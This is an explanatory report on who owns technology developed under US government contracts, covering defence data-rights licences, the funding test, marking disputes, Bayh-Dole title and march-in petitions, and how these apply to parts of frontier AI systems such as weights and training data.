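# Who Owns Technology That Private Firms Develop Under Government Contract, and What It Means for AI Models

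## What does a government get when it pays for technology?

Governments often pay companies to develop technology that does not yet exist, such as a warship, a vaccine or a piece of software. The contract sets the price and schedule and divides up the intellectual property (IP), which means intangible things the law lets someone control, such as inventions, designs, computer code and confidential technical knowledge. Under US rules, the company usually keeps title, or ownership, even though the government paid for the work. The government gets a licence, which is permission to use what the company owns.

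Under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, which took effect on 1 February 2026, the government receives an irrevocable licence to technical data and software, and the contractor keeps every right that the licence does not grant. This holds even when the government takes the widest standard licence, according to the department's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025), a manual for its own buyers. The government becomes the owner only if the creator formally transfers title, which is rare.

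Inventions follow the same pattern. *Defense Acquisitions* (DiNapoli, Tranquilli and Williams, 2023) traces this to the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which generally let small firms, universities and other nonprofits keep title to what they invented with federal money. In a 1983 memorandum, President Reagan extended the same treatment to contractors of every size, as far as the law allowed.

The case for leaving title with the company is that firms treat IP as capital and, according to the guidebook, fewer of them will invest in defence work or bid at all if the government takes too much of it. Congress has raised the opposite concern, that the department should not pay twice for the same work. Policy has shifted between these two concerns. The department once tried to acquire rights in all technical data, later assumed that it needed hardly any because it was buying more commercial products, and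 now prefers to negotiate licences to fit each programme.

### Four forms of protection

A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid, so its value depends on what the law lets the owner forbid. That power differs among patents, copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property Law* (2026) covers the basic federal rules for the first three.

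A patent covers an invention, such as a new machine, material or industrial process, if it is useful and not obvious. Nobody can patent an abstract idea or a law of nature. The inventor has to apply for the patent and disclose enough detail for a skilled person to make and use the invention. In return, the holder can stop everyone else from making, using, selling or importing it, usually for 20 years from the filing date.

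Copyright covers expression, including computer code. It arises automatically once an author writes the work down or saves it to a file, and for most works it lasts until 70 years after the author's death. It does not cover the ideas, processes or methods that a work describes. A rival who learns what a program does and writes new code to do the same job generally does not infringe the original's copyright.

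Trade secret law covers valuable confidential information of almost any kind: formulas, manufacturing processes, source code. The owner files no application, and protection has no fixed end date. But according to *Trade secret policy*, from the US patent office (USPTO), a trade secret exists only while three conditions hold: the information has economic value because it is not generally known, it is valuable to people who cannot legitimately obtain it, and the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The owner also has no remedy against a competitor who works out the same thing independently or reverse-engineers it from a product on sale. This explains much of the conflict in government contracting, where a company may accept an agency using its drawings but strongly object to the agency showing them to others.

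A contract can protect material that falls outside the other three. A customer can agree not to copy a dataset, publish a test result or use a system for a particular purpose, whether or not these count as IP. But the agreement binds only the parties who made it.

In US procurement law, "data rights" are the government's licence in a contractor's technical data and software. *Demystifying IP/Data Rights in Government Contracts* (Nash and Felder, 2024) describes them as a hybrid of copyright, trade secret and an owner's other exclusive rights. Data rights do not cover patents, so a government may have permission to copy a program but not to practise a patented method inside it, or the reverse.

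### What the company brings and what the contract produces

Few companies start a government job from nothing. For example, a firm might spend ten years and its own money developing a radar for merchant ships before a navy pays it to adapt the radar for a frigate. The firm's engineers then design a mount that can survive a nearby explosion and write new software to distinguish small drones from waves.

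The original antenna design, the signal-processing code and the firm's existing patents are background IP. This is intellectual property that a party brings to the work and either owned before the contract or develops outside it. The drawings of the mount and the new drone-detection software are foreground IP, which the firm creates while performing the contract. Some agreements call foreground IP "generated IP" or "results".

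The navy can normally expect a wide licence in the foreground and a much narrower one in the background. Nash and Felder use a similar case, in which a contract pays for changes to a product already on the market. The core product stays on commercial terms, and the government's wider rights apply only to the changes. For software, the defence rules allow this separation down to the level of a single subroutine. With some listed exceptions, the same rules bar contracting officers from requiring a firm to give up rights in privately funded software to win the contract.

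Broad rights in the foreground can be of little use without rights in the background. If the navy is allowed to give a rival manufacturer the drone-detection software but not the signal-processing code it runs on, the rival cannot build the radar. The Department of Defense guidebook describes such a system as having "Swiss cheese" data rights. A few privately funded components can leave the government dependent on their makers for parts and repairs across a whole system, even if public money paid for most of it.

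The background and foreground labels depend on whether the work was done inside or outside the contract, while the US defence rules on data depend mostly on who paid for it. Both tests give the same result in the radar example, but they can give different results, for instance when the firm spends its own money on an improvement while the navy's contract is still running.

### Title, licence and possession

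In debates over who "owns" publicly funded technology, people often confuse three questions: who has title, who has a licence and how broad it is, and who physically holds a copy. Each question can have a different answer for the same piece of software.

If the navy has unlimited rights in the drone-detection software, it may use, change and disclose the software, and let others use it, for any purpose. The firm still has title and can keep selling the software to other customers, because the government's licence is not exclusive. But the navy can give the software to the firm's competitors, who may then sell it themselves, as Nash and Felder point out. Title is therefore worth much less under a licence this wide than under a narrow one, where it keeps nearly all of its commercial value and "the company owns it" fairly describes the practical position.

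Governments most often have trouble with possession, because a licence does not itself provide a copy. The government receives only the deliverables, the items that the contract obliges the company to hand over, and its rights are, in the guidebook's words, "useless without delivery". According to the guidebook, paying for an item's development does not automatically entitle a programme to get the data later. A standard clause lets buyers order some data afterwards, but only data that the contractor generated under that contract. It does not cover material that the contractor merely used in the work, which will often be background IP.

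The US armed forces have several times bought equipment without securing the technical data or data rights they later needed. When the Army bought the Stryker armoured vehicle, it did not obtain the technical data rights it needed to put spare parts out to competition. DiNapoli and colleagues report that it later tried to buy the technical data package, but the contractor declined to sell. The F-35 fighter programme does formally receive data, but an official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, that the data are often out of date because they are static extracts from the contractor's systems. The programme contracts for access to those systems to see current data. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) also describes F/A-18 maintainers who tried for over a decade to buy data rights for some radio-frequency cables, failed, and now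 take the cables from grounded aircraft.

GAO chose its five programmes partly because they had known data-rights problems, so these cases cannot show how common such problems are. GAO also cites a broader survey sent to more than 200 defence programmes. Half of those that responded reported gaps in data or rights that hindered competitive purchasing and the government's ability to do its own maintenance. The programme offices were describing their own difficulties, but their answers make the mistakes on the Stryker and the F-35 look less isolated.

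Conversely, the government can have a copy but little freedom to use it. Even if the government thinks a contractor has wrongly marked a delivered file as restricted, it must respect the marking until the dispute is resolved, which can take a long time.

### The kinds of agreement

The type of agreement matters because it determines what happens when the parties leave these points open.

The U.S. government normally pays for technology through a procurement contract. Under the U.S. Code (2021), agencies use one when their main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. Acquisition regulations provide standard licence terms, one set for the Defense Department and another for civilian agencies.

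A grant supports a public purpose instead of buying something for the government. The U.S. Code section *Using grant agreements* reserves grants for work in which the agency does not expect to be substantially involved. Grants fund much university research.

An other transaction agreement falls outside the ordinary procurement rules. For defence research, the U.S. Code defines it as a transaction other than a contract, cooperative agreement or grant. The Defense Acquisition University's *Research Other Transactions* lists freely negotiable IP terms among the advantages of these agreements, and advises that the government should, where practicable, contribute no more money than the other parties do. In a procurement contract, standard clauses give the government a licence that depends on who funded the work. Those clauses do not apply automatically to an other transaction agreement, so the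 government has to write the rights it wants into the agreement.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory and an outside partner, often a company, work together on a project. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and IP but does not pay the partner, though the partner may pay the laboratory.

Under a contract to operate a government laboratory, the government owns the site and most of the equipment, while a company, university or nonprofit employs the staff and runs the laboratory. Most of the US Energy Department's national laboratories work this way, so much of what looks like in-house government science is done by contractors.

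### The parts of a frontier AI system

With the radar, an engineer could point to the new mount and the new software. A frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, has more parts, and they depend on one another more closely. A government and a company could disagree about the rights in any of these:

- Training data: the text, code, images, human ratings and other examples from which the model learns. The company may itself hold some of this only under licence.
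- Training code: the programs that prepare the data, define the neural network and run the training across thousands of chips.
- Base weights: the numbers that the network has learned by the end of general training. Together with the code that runs them they make up a working model, which engineers call the base model.
- Fine-tuned weights: the numbers after further training for a particular customer or task. Fine-tuning can alter every base weight, or it can leave them alone and add a small separate set.
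- Intermediate checkpoints: copies of the weights that engineers save partway through training, so that they can restart after a failure or study how the model changed.
- Evaluation results: scores, transcripts and reports from tests of what the model can do and how it goes wrong.
- Logs: records of the training run, such as settings and hardware faults, and later of what users asked the model and what it produced.
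- Know-how: practical knowledge of how to build and run the system, such as which mixtures of data work and which experiments failed. Staff carry much of it in their heads.

What the agency actually holds varies widely across this list. An agency that uses a model over the internet sends questions and gets answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. If the company hands over the final weights, the agency can run the model on its own machines, but it still lacks the training code, the intermediate checkpoints and the staff who know why earlier training attempts failed.

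## How do US contracts divide rights in data and software?

In a standard US defence contract, the government's licence in technical data and software depends mainly on who paid for development. The government gets the widest licence if it paid for everything, a narrow one if the contractor did, and one in between if they shared the cost. There are many exceptions, and a contractor can lose its restrictions on the government's use if it mishandles the paperwork.

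### The rules in force since February 2026

The rules are in Part 227 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds defence terms to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that most federal agencies follow. Since 1 February 2026, the Department of Defense has used a replacement text. It introduced the text through class deviation 2026-O0036, an order to depart from the published regulation for a class of contracts. The deviation merges two long-standing clauses, 252.227-7013 for technical data and 252.227-7014 for software, into a single clause, 252.227-7989.

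The merger changed the layout more than the substance. *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), the August 2025 version of clause -7013, keeps nearly the same definitions, funding test and time limits. A webinar on the new text, *Restructured, Streamlined, Ready*, also describes consolidation and plain-language editing.

The editing introduced some errors. The exceptions for privately funded software refer to paragraphs 12 to 15 of a list that ends at 11, and the notice that contractors must put on restricted software still cites the old -7014 clause. Another error could limit the government's rights. The Department of Defense's instructions to contracting officers give the government unlimited rights in corrections or changes to data and software that it supplied, but the new clause covers "Government-furnished corrections or changes", which, read literally, leaves out changes that the contractor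 makes. A contractor could argue for the literal reading because the contract contains the clause rather than the instructions.

The deviation stays in force until the department rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. The Department of War (a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025) lists these orders and their revisions in *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, which showed no revision to Part 227 in spring 2026. Permanent rules would have to go through public comment, which the consultancy Redstone GCI reported the government was planning for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The deviation would stay in force until a proposed rule became final.

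### What each licence allows

The rules treat technical data and computer software separately. Under the Department of Defense's definitions, technical data means recorded scientific or technical information, such as drawings, test reports and manuals. Computer software means programs and source code, plus the algorithms, design details and similar material that would let someone recreate them, but not databases. Model weights are harder to classify under these definitions than drawings or ordinary programs.

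Unlimited rights, as in the earlier example of the drone-detection software, allow any use or disclosure, even publication.

Under government purpose rights, the government can use the material internally without restriction but can share it outside only for government purposes. A "government purpose" is any activity to which the US government is a party. The definition expressly includes competitive procurement, so the government can give one firm's drawings to its rivals to let them bid for the next order. It also includes cooperative agreements with international or multinational defence organisations, and sales or transfers to foreign governments or international organisations, though export controls still apply. It excludes commercial use, which stays with the contractor.

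Limited rights apply to technical data and mostly keep it within the government. Officials may read, copy and work from the data, but they may not use it to manufacture the item or pass it to outsiders without the contractor's written permission. There are exceptions for emergency repairs, for independent advisers who help the government manage the programme, and for foreign governments that need the data for evaluation or information, though the last exception doesn't cover detailed manufacturing data.

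Restricted rights are the software equivalent. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the government may run the program on only one computer at a time. This limit suits a program on a ship's console better than a service that runs on many servers. The government may make backups, modify the program, and transfer it to another agency if it destroys its own copies. Outside contractors may work on the code for a few listed purposes, such as fixing faults or making it work with other programs, but they may not decompile or reverse-engineer it.

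The parties can also negotiate a special licence that gives the government more rights than the standard terms or, if the government gets something in return, fewer. The government may not accept less than limited rights in technical data or restricted rights in software. Neither side has to depart from the standard terms. If the government has limited or restricted rights and asks for more, the contractor must promptly enter negotiations but does not have to agree.

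### The funding test

The standard licence follows from the source of development funds:

- Government funds only: unlimited rights.
- A mixture of government and private funds: government purpose rights.
- Private funds only: limited rights in technical data, restricted rights in software.

The government's rights in technical data about a product or process depend on who paid to develop the product or process, not on who paid for the document. If a company designs a pump at its own expense and the navy later pays for a set of drawings, the navy generally gets only limited rights in the drawings. Who paid for the document matters only when the data do not describe a product or process, as in a purely conceptual study.

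Whether development counts as privately funded depends on accounting. Private expense means costs that the contractor did not allocate to a government contract, or that it charged to indirect cost pools. These pools hold overheads, often including general research, that the firm spreads across all its work. The prices of government contracts usually include a share of these overheads, so some taxpayer money counts as private expense. This rule benefits contractors. Under a less favorable rule, overruns on a fixed-price contract do not count as private funding. If a firm agrees to develop something for a fixed price of $10 million and has to spend $12 million to finish it, the government still gets unlimited rights.

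It also matters when development ends, because money spent afterward does not count as development funding. A physical item counts as developed once it exists and tests or analysis show a high probability that it will work as intended, even if it is not ready for sale. A program counts as developed once it has run successfully on a computer and passed enough testing to show that it should do its job. A firm that finishes development with its own money before signing a contract is in a much stronger position than one that uses government money to finish a promising design.

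The definition of mixed funding has no minimum share, so the same standard licence applies whether a firm paid 95% of a component's cost or 5%. Contractors can limit the effect of this rule by dividing the work into parts, because agencies should apply the funding test at the lowest practicable level. A firm with good records can keep a privately funded subcomponent under limited rights even when the government paid for the larger assembly. If the firm cannot separate the costs, it will have trouble defending the restriction.

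### Unlimited rights regardless of funding

Some material carries unlimited rights even if the contractor paid for all the development behind it. The Department of Defense's list includes:

- "form, fit, and function" data, which describe an item's dimensions, connections and performance well enough for someone to identify an interchangeable replacement;
- data needed for installation, operation, maintenance or training, except detailed manufacturing or process data;
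- studies, analyses and test data, where the contract specified that work as part of the job;
- manuals and other software documentation that the contract requires the firm to deliver;
- material that is already public, or that the contractor released earlier without restrictions;
- material in which the government already has unlimited rights under another contract, or on which earlier restrictions have expired.

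Most of these categories let the government use and replace what it bought without revealing how the contractor makes it. For example, they would cover a pump's maintenance manual but not the heat treatment that makes its casing strong. Many repair disputes are about data that is close to the boundary between repair and manufacturing, such as when a mechanic cannot fix a part without information that would also help a competitor make one.

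Test data is an exception. If the contract requires the firm to test a privately developed item and report the results, the government gets unlimited rights in that report, but its rights in the item's design stay narrow.

### The five-year period

Government purpose rights last five years by default, though either side may ask for a different period. When the period ends, the government's rights become unlimited, including the right to let other companies use the material commercially.

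The period starts when the parties sign the contract, modification or option that required the development, not when the contractor delivers. If a firm signs in March 2026 and delivers a component in March 2029, it has two years of commercial exclusivity left. On a long project, the period could run out before the technology is ready to sell. A company sharing the cost of slow development therefore has good reason to negotiate a longer period before it signs.

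During the period, only the contractor may use the material commercially or license others to do so. Anyone outside the government who receives it must either sign a nondisclosure agreement or hold a government contract with equivalent terms. The standard nondisclosure agreement lets the original contractor sue the recipient directly. But the contractor agrees to seek relief for misuse only from that recipient, not from the government. This may be poor protection if the recipient is a small supplier with little money.

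Small businesses keep much stronger rights under two federal research programmes, Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer. The government normally holds only limited or restricted rights in the data and software they produce for 20 years from the contract award. It then gets government purpose rights, which never become unlimited rights. An agency may not require a business to grant it broader rights as a condition of the award.

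### Commercial software

The funding test does not apply to commercial software. The Department of Defense generally buys it under the licence the seller usually gives the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal procurement law or does not meet the user's needs. No standard clause adds rights, so the department has to negotiate if it wants more, such as source code or permission to share the program with another contractor.

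The definition of commercial software is broad. Software qualifies if it is of a kind that people develop or regularly use for nongovernmental purposes, and if the seller has sold, leased or licensed it to the public, has offered to, or will have it on the market in time for delivery under the contract. It still qualifies if it needs only minor modification to meet the government's requirements. A modification is minor if it does not significantly alter the software's nongovernmental function or purpose, or if sellers customarily provide that type of modification in the commercial market.

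The government may use technical data about privately funded commercial hardware internally, but not to manufacture more of it, and generally may not give the data to third parties. If the government paid for part of the hardware's development, clause -7989 and its funding test govern the data about that part. The deviation has no matching rule for commercial software. The department can require documentation of changes it paid for, but as long as the program still counts as commercial, the licence sets the government's rights. A software company therefore has a strong incentive to present government-funded work as a minor modification of a product it already sells.

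### A radar contract under all the categories

The frigate radar from the previous section shows how the categories fit together. The firm developed the original radar for merchant ships, and the navy paid for a shock-resistant mount and drone-detection software. Suppose the navy and the firm also split the cost of a new cooling unit. Before the contract, the firm had used its own money to develop a jam-resistant receiver and a program to control it, both designed only for warships and never offered to commercial customers.

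| Part of the radar | Who paid | The navy's standard licence | Can the navy give it to a rival manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings of the mount | Navy | Unlimited rights | Yes, for any purpose |
| Drone-detection software | Navy | Unlimited rights | Yes, for any purpose |
| Drawings of the cooling unit | Both | Government purpose rights, then unlimited | Yes, but only for government work in the first five years |
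| Drawings of the receiver | Firm | Limited rights | Only for emergency repair |
| Receiver control program | Firm | Restricted rights | Only for listed tasks, such as fixing faults |
| Operating and maintenance manual | Either | Unlimited rights | Yes, for any purpose |
| Drawings of the merchant-ship antenna | Firm | Standard licence for commercial product data | Only for emergency repair |
| Signal-processing code sold with the merchant radar | Firm | The firm's usual commercial licence | Only if that licence permits it |

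Suppose the navy now wants a second company to build receivers. Limited rights do not allow this, so the navy would need a specifically negotiated licence. Contracting officers should generally seek one only if they need to disclose the data outside the government, or if the savings from competition will probably exceed the price of the extra rights. They should also consider alternatives, such as publishing performance requirements and inviting other designs, asking the firm to qualify a second source itself, or lending receivers from navy stock to companies that want to reverse-engineer them.

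### From the bid to a dispute

A contractor must claim its restrictions before it wins the contract. Each bidder lists the technical data and software it intends to deliver with restrictions, the reason for each restriction and the category of rights it claims. If the list is missing, the contracting officer must give the bidder a chance to add it, but a bidder that still does not provide it cannot win the contract.

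The government may not demand rights in privately funded technology, but it can consider the effect of bidders' restrictions when it compares bids. The navy could therefore prefer a slightly worse radar that several companies can repair. This gives the government a good deal of leverage while companies are still competing for the work.

The winning bidder's list becomes an attachment to the contract. It records the firm's claims but does not settle whether they are right. The firm can add items later only if it has new information, or if it left them out by accident and including them would not have materially affected the choice of winner. It may deliver an item with a restrictive marking only if the item is on the list.

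The contract should also list each piece of data or software that the firm must deliver, with a separate price for each where practicable. If the navy is not yet sure what it will need, it can include the clause that lets it order data or software later. It can then place orders until three years after it accepts the last item other than data or software, or three years after the contract ends, whichever is later. If delivered technical data do not meet the contract's requirements, the navy can withhold up to 10% of the contract price until the firm corrects them or the parties agree on a price reduction.

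At delivery, the firm has to mark restricted material with wording that the clause prescribes. The government may presume that it has unlimited rights in anything that arrives without a restrictive marking. The firm has six months to ask permission to add a missing marking. It must show that the omission was accidental and accept that the government is not liable for anything it disclosed in the meantime. If the navy has already sent the receiver drawings to other companies without restrictions, the contracting officer should not grant permission.

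The rules distinguish a marking with the wrong wording from one that makes an unjustified claim. If the wording is wrong, the government can tell the firm to fix it and, after 60 days, correct or remove it at the firm's expense. If the wording is right but the government doubts the claim behind it, the contracting officer has to use a formal challenge:

1. The contracting officer needs reasonable grounds to doubt the restriction. Wanting more rights is not enough.
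2. The officer can ask the firm for an explanation and records, then send a written challenge.
3. The firm normally has 60 days to respond. If it does not, the officer decides against it.
4. If it does respond, the officer reviews the evidence and issues a final decision, which the firm can appeal.

For ordinary defence products, the contractor must keep records. For commercial products, the contracting officer must presume private funding unless evidence shows otherwise, and a firm's silence alone is not enough. In both cases, the government generally has six years from final payment or delivery, whichever is later, to challenge a contractor's marking. It may disregard the marking before the dispute is over only if the head of the agency finds urgent or compelling circumstances.

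In *Boeing v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2020), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in federal contract disputes, clarified what a contractor may write on its data. Boeing had delivered data in which the Air Force had unlimited rights, with a notice warning people outside the government not to use the data without permission. The Air Force rejected the notice because it was not among the authorised markings. The court held that the contract's marking clause limits the wording only of markings that restrict the government's rights, so a contractor could use its own wording to warn third parties. It sent the case back to determine whether Boeing's notice restricted the government's rights.

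In *FlightSafety International v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2025), the contractor, FlightSafety, had put restrictive markings on commercial technical data of the kind needed for operation, maintenance or training. It argued that the government could not challenge the markings because private money had paid for the development. The court held that the government could challenge them, and that they were improper because they conflicted with the government's broad rights in that kind of data.

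Together the decisions give the owner some protection even when the government has unlimited rights. Boeing can mark its drawings to warn third parties against unauthorized use, but a contractor cannot use a marking to stop the government from sharing data that the government has the right to share. The *Boeing* decision depended on the clause's reference to restrictions "on the Government's rights". The 2026 clause keeps that wording, so the same reasoning probably applies to new contracts.

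### The civilian clause

Civilian agencies generally use a different clause, FAR 52.227-14, *Rights in Data—General*. It gives the government unlimited rights in data "first produced in the performance of" the contract, and its definition of data includes software. The government's rights therefore depend mainly on when the contractor created the material rather than on who paid for it.

Civilian contracts have no intermediate category like government purpose rights. If a civilian agency bought the radar and shared the cost of the cooling unit, it would normally get unlimited rights at once in the drawings that the firm first produced under the contract, and the firm would not get five years of commercial exclusivity. A company that contributes its own money to a civilian project can therefore be worse off than on a defence project, unless it negotiates different terms.

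In other ways the civilian clause is more favorable to contractors. Under the basic version, a firm can withhold privately developed software and confidential data about privately developed items, and deliver form, fit and function data instead. An agency that wants the withheld material must add optional language to the contract. If the firm claims copyright, with the agency's permission, in software first produced under the contract, the government's copyright licence does not include the right to distribute copies to the public.

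### The pending defence bill

Congress may change the defence rules through the annual defence authorisation bill, mainly because of complaints about repairs. *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines 'significant' issues* (Roll Call, 2026) reported on a letter in which the Marine Corps' second-ranking officer described how contractors' limits on repair data affect the Marines. According to *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026), the armed forces want more access to technical data, while companies fear losing revenue and control of their IP.

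In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee backed right-to-repair measures (D'Urso, 2026). One amendment, from Representative Pat Harrigan, would ensure that the Defense Department could get the critical technical data it needs to maintain and repair equipment, according to Ripon Advance (2026). The full House passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate committee's version failed to reach the Senate floor (POGO, 2026).

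The bill was still not law in early December. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a text dated 8 December, includes a section on carrying out GAO's recommendations about technical data for a single aircraft programme, the F-35. Harrigan's amendment is broader, but his office describes it as dealing with obtaining repair data. It could give the government more copies of such data without much changing how the government's licence depends on funding.

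## Who owns the inventions, and what are march-in rights?

The data rules don't cover patents, for which the US relies mainly on the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. The Act gives the government a free licence when the contractor keeps title to an invention. It also lets an agency force the owner to license the invention to someone else. This power, called march-in rights, gets a great deal of attention, but GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) found that no agency had ever used it as of February 2026.

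Before 1980 the government usually kept title to the inventions it funded. It had accumulated some 28,000 patents and licensed very few of them to companies, according to *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?*, a summer 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. Supporters of the Act argued that government ownership was leaving useful inventions unused. The patent count is weaker evidence for this than it looks because, as the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out in 1996, many of the patents came from defence research, where contractors had already turned down the chance to take title.

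### From invention to title

The Act applies to "subject inventions", meaning inventions that a contractor conceived or "first actually reduced to practice" in work under a federal funding agreement. Conceiving an invention means forming a complete and definite idea of it. Reducing it to practice means building it, or carrying out the process, and showing that it works. "Contractor" includes universities and other grant recipients.

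Either event is enough. Suppose an engineer at the radar firm worked out a new way to damp vibration while the firm was paying for its own research, and the firm built the first working version two years later under its navy contract. The damper is a subject invention, even though the idea was developed privately. Filing a patent application before signing the contract would not change this, because an application is not a working version. To keep an invention outside the Act, a company therefore has to both think of it and get it working outside the contract.

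The contractor then has to meet a series of deadlines, which GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026) sets out:

1. The inventor reports the invention to the employer, which must disclose it to the funding agency within two months.
2. The employer normally has two years after that disclosure to "elect title", which means telling the agency that it will keep ownership. Publishing the invention can shorten this period.
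3. The employer typically has to apply for a patent within a year of electing title. The application must acknowledge the federal support.
4. Once it has the patent, the employer must try to commercialise the invention and report periodically on its efforts.

Contractors do not always want the patent. GAO examined about 50,000 inventions that funding recipients disclosed to 30 agencies in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Recipients had chosen to take title to 56% and declined it for 21%, and most of the rest were still under evaluation. Low commercial potential was the reason for 72% of the refusals. Large companies declined title to 28% of their inventions, compared with 8% for small companies. One group GAO interviewed suggested that larger organisations know more about alternatives to patents, including trade secrets.

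When the contractor keeps title, the government gets a nonexclusive, irrevocable licence and pays no royalties. The licence covers work that others do on the government's behalf, so the navy could hire a rival to build the patented damper for its own ships. The rival could not sell dampers to merchant shipping lines without the owner's permission. The licence resembles government purpose rights in data in this respect, but it does not widen after five years as those rights do.

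If a contractor fails to disclose an invention, elect title or file for a patent on time, the agency can take ownership of the invention. According to the law firm WSGR, abandoning a patent application partway through has the same effect. In *Campbell Plastics v. Brownlee* (2004), a small firm developing parts of a gas mask for the Army described its new welding method piecemeal in progress reports but never submitted the disclosure form that its contract required. The Federal Circuit let the Army take title to the resulting patent.

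### Large companies have title by presidential policy

The Act's section on electing title covers only nonprofits and small businesses, as the text in Counsel Stack's *35 U.S.C. § 202* shows. Large companies rely instead on Reagan's 1983 memorandum and Executive Order 12591, which he signed in April 1987. The order told agencies to grant title to contractors of any size in exchange for royalty-free use by the government.

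The march-in section, in OpenJurist's *35 USC 203*, also refers only to small businesses and nonprofits. But a later section of the Act requires agencies to include march-in rights and the government's licence in their funding agreements with everyone else. A large company therefore has the same main obligations as a university. Its claim to ownership is less secure because a president could change the policy for new contracts with large companies without Congress, whereas changing the rule for small firms would take a new statute.

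### What *Stanford v. Roche* decided

In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the Supreme Court considered whether federal funding by itself gives the contractor title to an employee's invention. Mark Holodniy, a research fellow at Stanford, had signed an agreement promising to assign his inventions to the university. He then spent several months at the company Cetus learning a technique for copying DNA. To get access, he signed a second agreement, which used the words "do hereby assign" to transfer to Cetus any inventions that came out of the visit.

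Back at Stanford, Holodniy and his colleagues developed a test that measured the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. Federal money paid for some of the research, and Stanford patented the test. Roche, which had bought the relevant part of Cetus, sold HIV test kits, and Stanford sued it for infringement. A lower court found that Holodniy's agreement with Stanford was only a promise to transfer rights later, while his agreement with Cetus transferred them immediately. Roche therefore owned a share of the patents.

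Stanford argued that the Bayh-Dole Act overrode the Cetus agreement by automatically giving title to the federally funded university. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2. An invention belongs first to its inventor, and a contractor can "retain" title under the Act only if it has already obtained title from the inventor. Since 2018, the regulations have required contractors to have their research staff assign subject inventions to them in writing. When a company's researchers also hold university posts or consult for other firms, the wording of individual employment agreements can still decide who owns a federally funded patent.

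### How march-in works

An agency that marches in does not become the owner. It requires the patent's owner or exclusive licensee to license a "responsible applicant" on reasonable terms, and if they refuse, it can grant the licence itself. The agency can do this only on one of four grounds:

- The owner has not taken effective steps to achieve "practical application" of the invention, and is not expected to within a reasonable time.
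- A licence is necessary to meet a health or safety need that the owner or its licensees are not reasonably satisfying.
- Federal regulations require some public use of the invention, and the owner or its licensees are not reasonably satisfying the requirement.
- An exclusive licensee for the US market has broken its agreement to manufacture substantially in the United States, or the owner never obtained that agreement or a waiver.

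Only the agency that funded the invention can march in. It may act on its own initiative or in response to an outside petition. Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited*, a law firm's account of the regulations, describes the procedure. The agency first writes to the contractor to ask for an informal consultation, and the contractor has 30 days to respond. Within 120 days of the consultation, the agency must either begin formal proceedings or tell the contractor that it will not. In formal proceedings, the contractor can request a hearing, and the agency must conduct fact-finding if the parties dispute material facts. The head of the agency or a delegate makes the decision.

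The losing owner or licensee can then petition the US Court of Federal Claims. If the agency relied on lack of practical application or on a public-use requirement, its decision has no effect until the appeals are over, according to FindLaw's *35 U.S.C. § 203*. Decisions based on health and safety or domestic manufacturing are not automatically delayed under the statute, so an agency that wanted a quick result would have good reason to rely on those grounds.

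### The refused petitions

Agencies have received about a dozen march-in petitions and refused them all. Most concerned the price of drugs or other medical technologies.

The first march-in request came in 1997 from CellPro, which sold a device for separating stem cells from bone marrow. CellPro had lost a patent case against Johns Hopkins University and its licensees, and it asked for a licence so that patients could keep using the device. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the Hopkins research, refused. It found that Hopkins and its licensee Baxter were taking effective steps to bring their own device to market. The court had also allowed CellPro's device to stay available in the meantime, so NIH saw no unmet health need.

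Price became the main issue with Norvir, an HIV drug whose maker, Abbott, had raised its US price about fivefold. In 2004, NIH refused to march in. NIH's position across such cases, as Cummings (2026) summarises it in *The Bayh-Dole Tripwire*, was that a high price did not by itself show a lack of practical application when the drug was widely available.

The hardest test of that position was the petitions over Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug. The University of California had made the underlying inventions with grants from the health and defence departments. GAO reports that the drug could cost up to $178,000 a year without insurance, and one person GAO interviewed put the price in other rich countries at $30,000 to $57,000. Petitioners argued that price is one of the terms covered by the Act's definition of practical application, which requires that the invention's benefits be "available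 to the public on reasonable terms".

The health department issued its last refusal in March 2023, again noting that the drug was widely available. It added that march-in would probably not lower the price, given how long the proceedings would take and how little time the patents had left. The petitions had begun in 2016, and the three patents were due to expire between May 2026 and August 2027.

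### The 2023 proposal on price

In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, published draft guidance that would have let agencies consider price. An agency could ask whether an unreasonable price was keeping a product from achieving practical application, or whether a seller was exploiting a health or safety need with an extreme and unjustified price. NIST did not say how to decide when a price was unreasonable. It illustrated the guidance with eight imaginary cases, three of them about drugs, but discussed price only in the cases about water purification and respiratory masks.

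The guidance would have been voluntary, but it drew 51,762 comments for or against, about 91% of them in favour. Most were part of an organised campaign, since 98% of all comments followed one of nine templates. Among the 1,022 comments written individually, GAO found 656 in favour and 366 against. All 52 universities that commented were opposed.

Officials also disagreed among themselves about including price, and in December 2025 NIST told GAO that it had no timetable for finishing the guidance. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration formally withdrew it.

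Opponents argued that Congress never gave agencies this power. In its comment to NIST, the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that none of the four grounds mentions price and said that Congress would have explicitly authorized price controls if it had wanted them. Supporters can point to the phrase "reasonable terms" in the definition of practical application, a term used in the first ground. Both readings are plausible, and no court has had to choose between them because no agency has marched in.

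### The letter to Harvard

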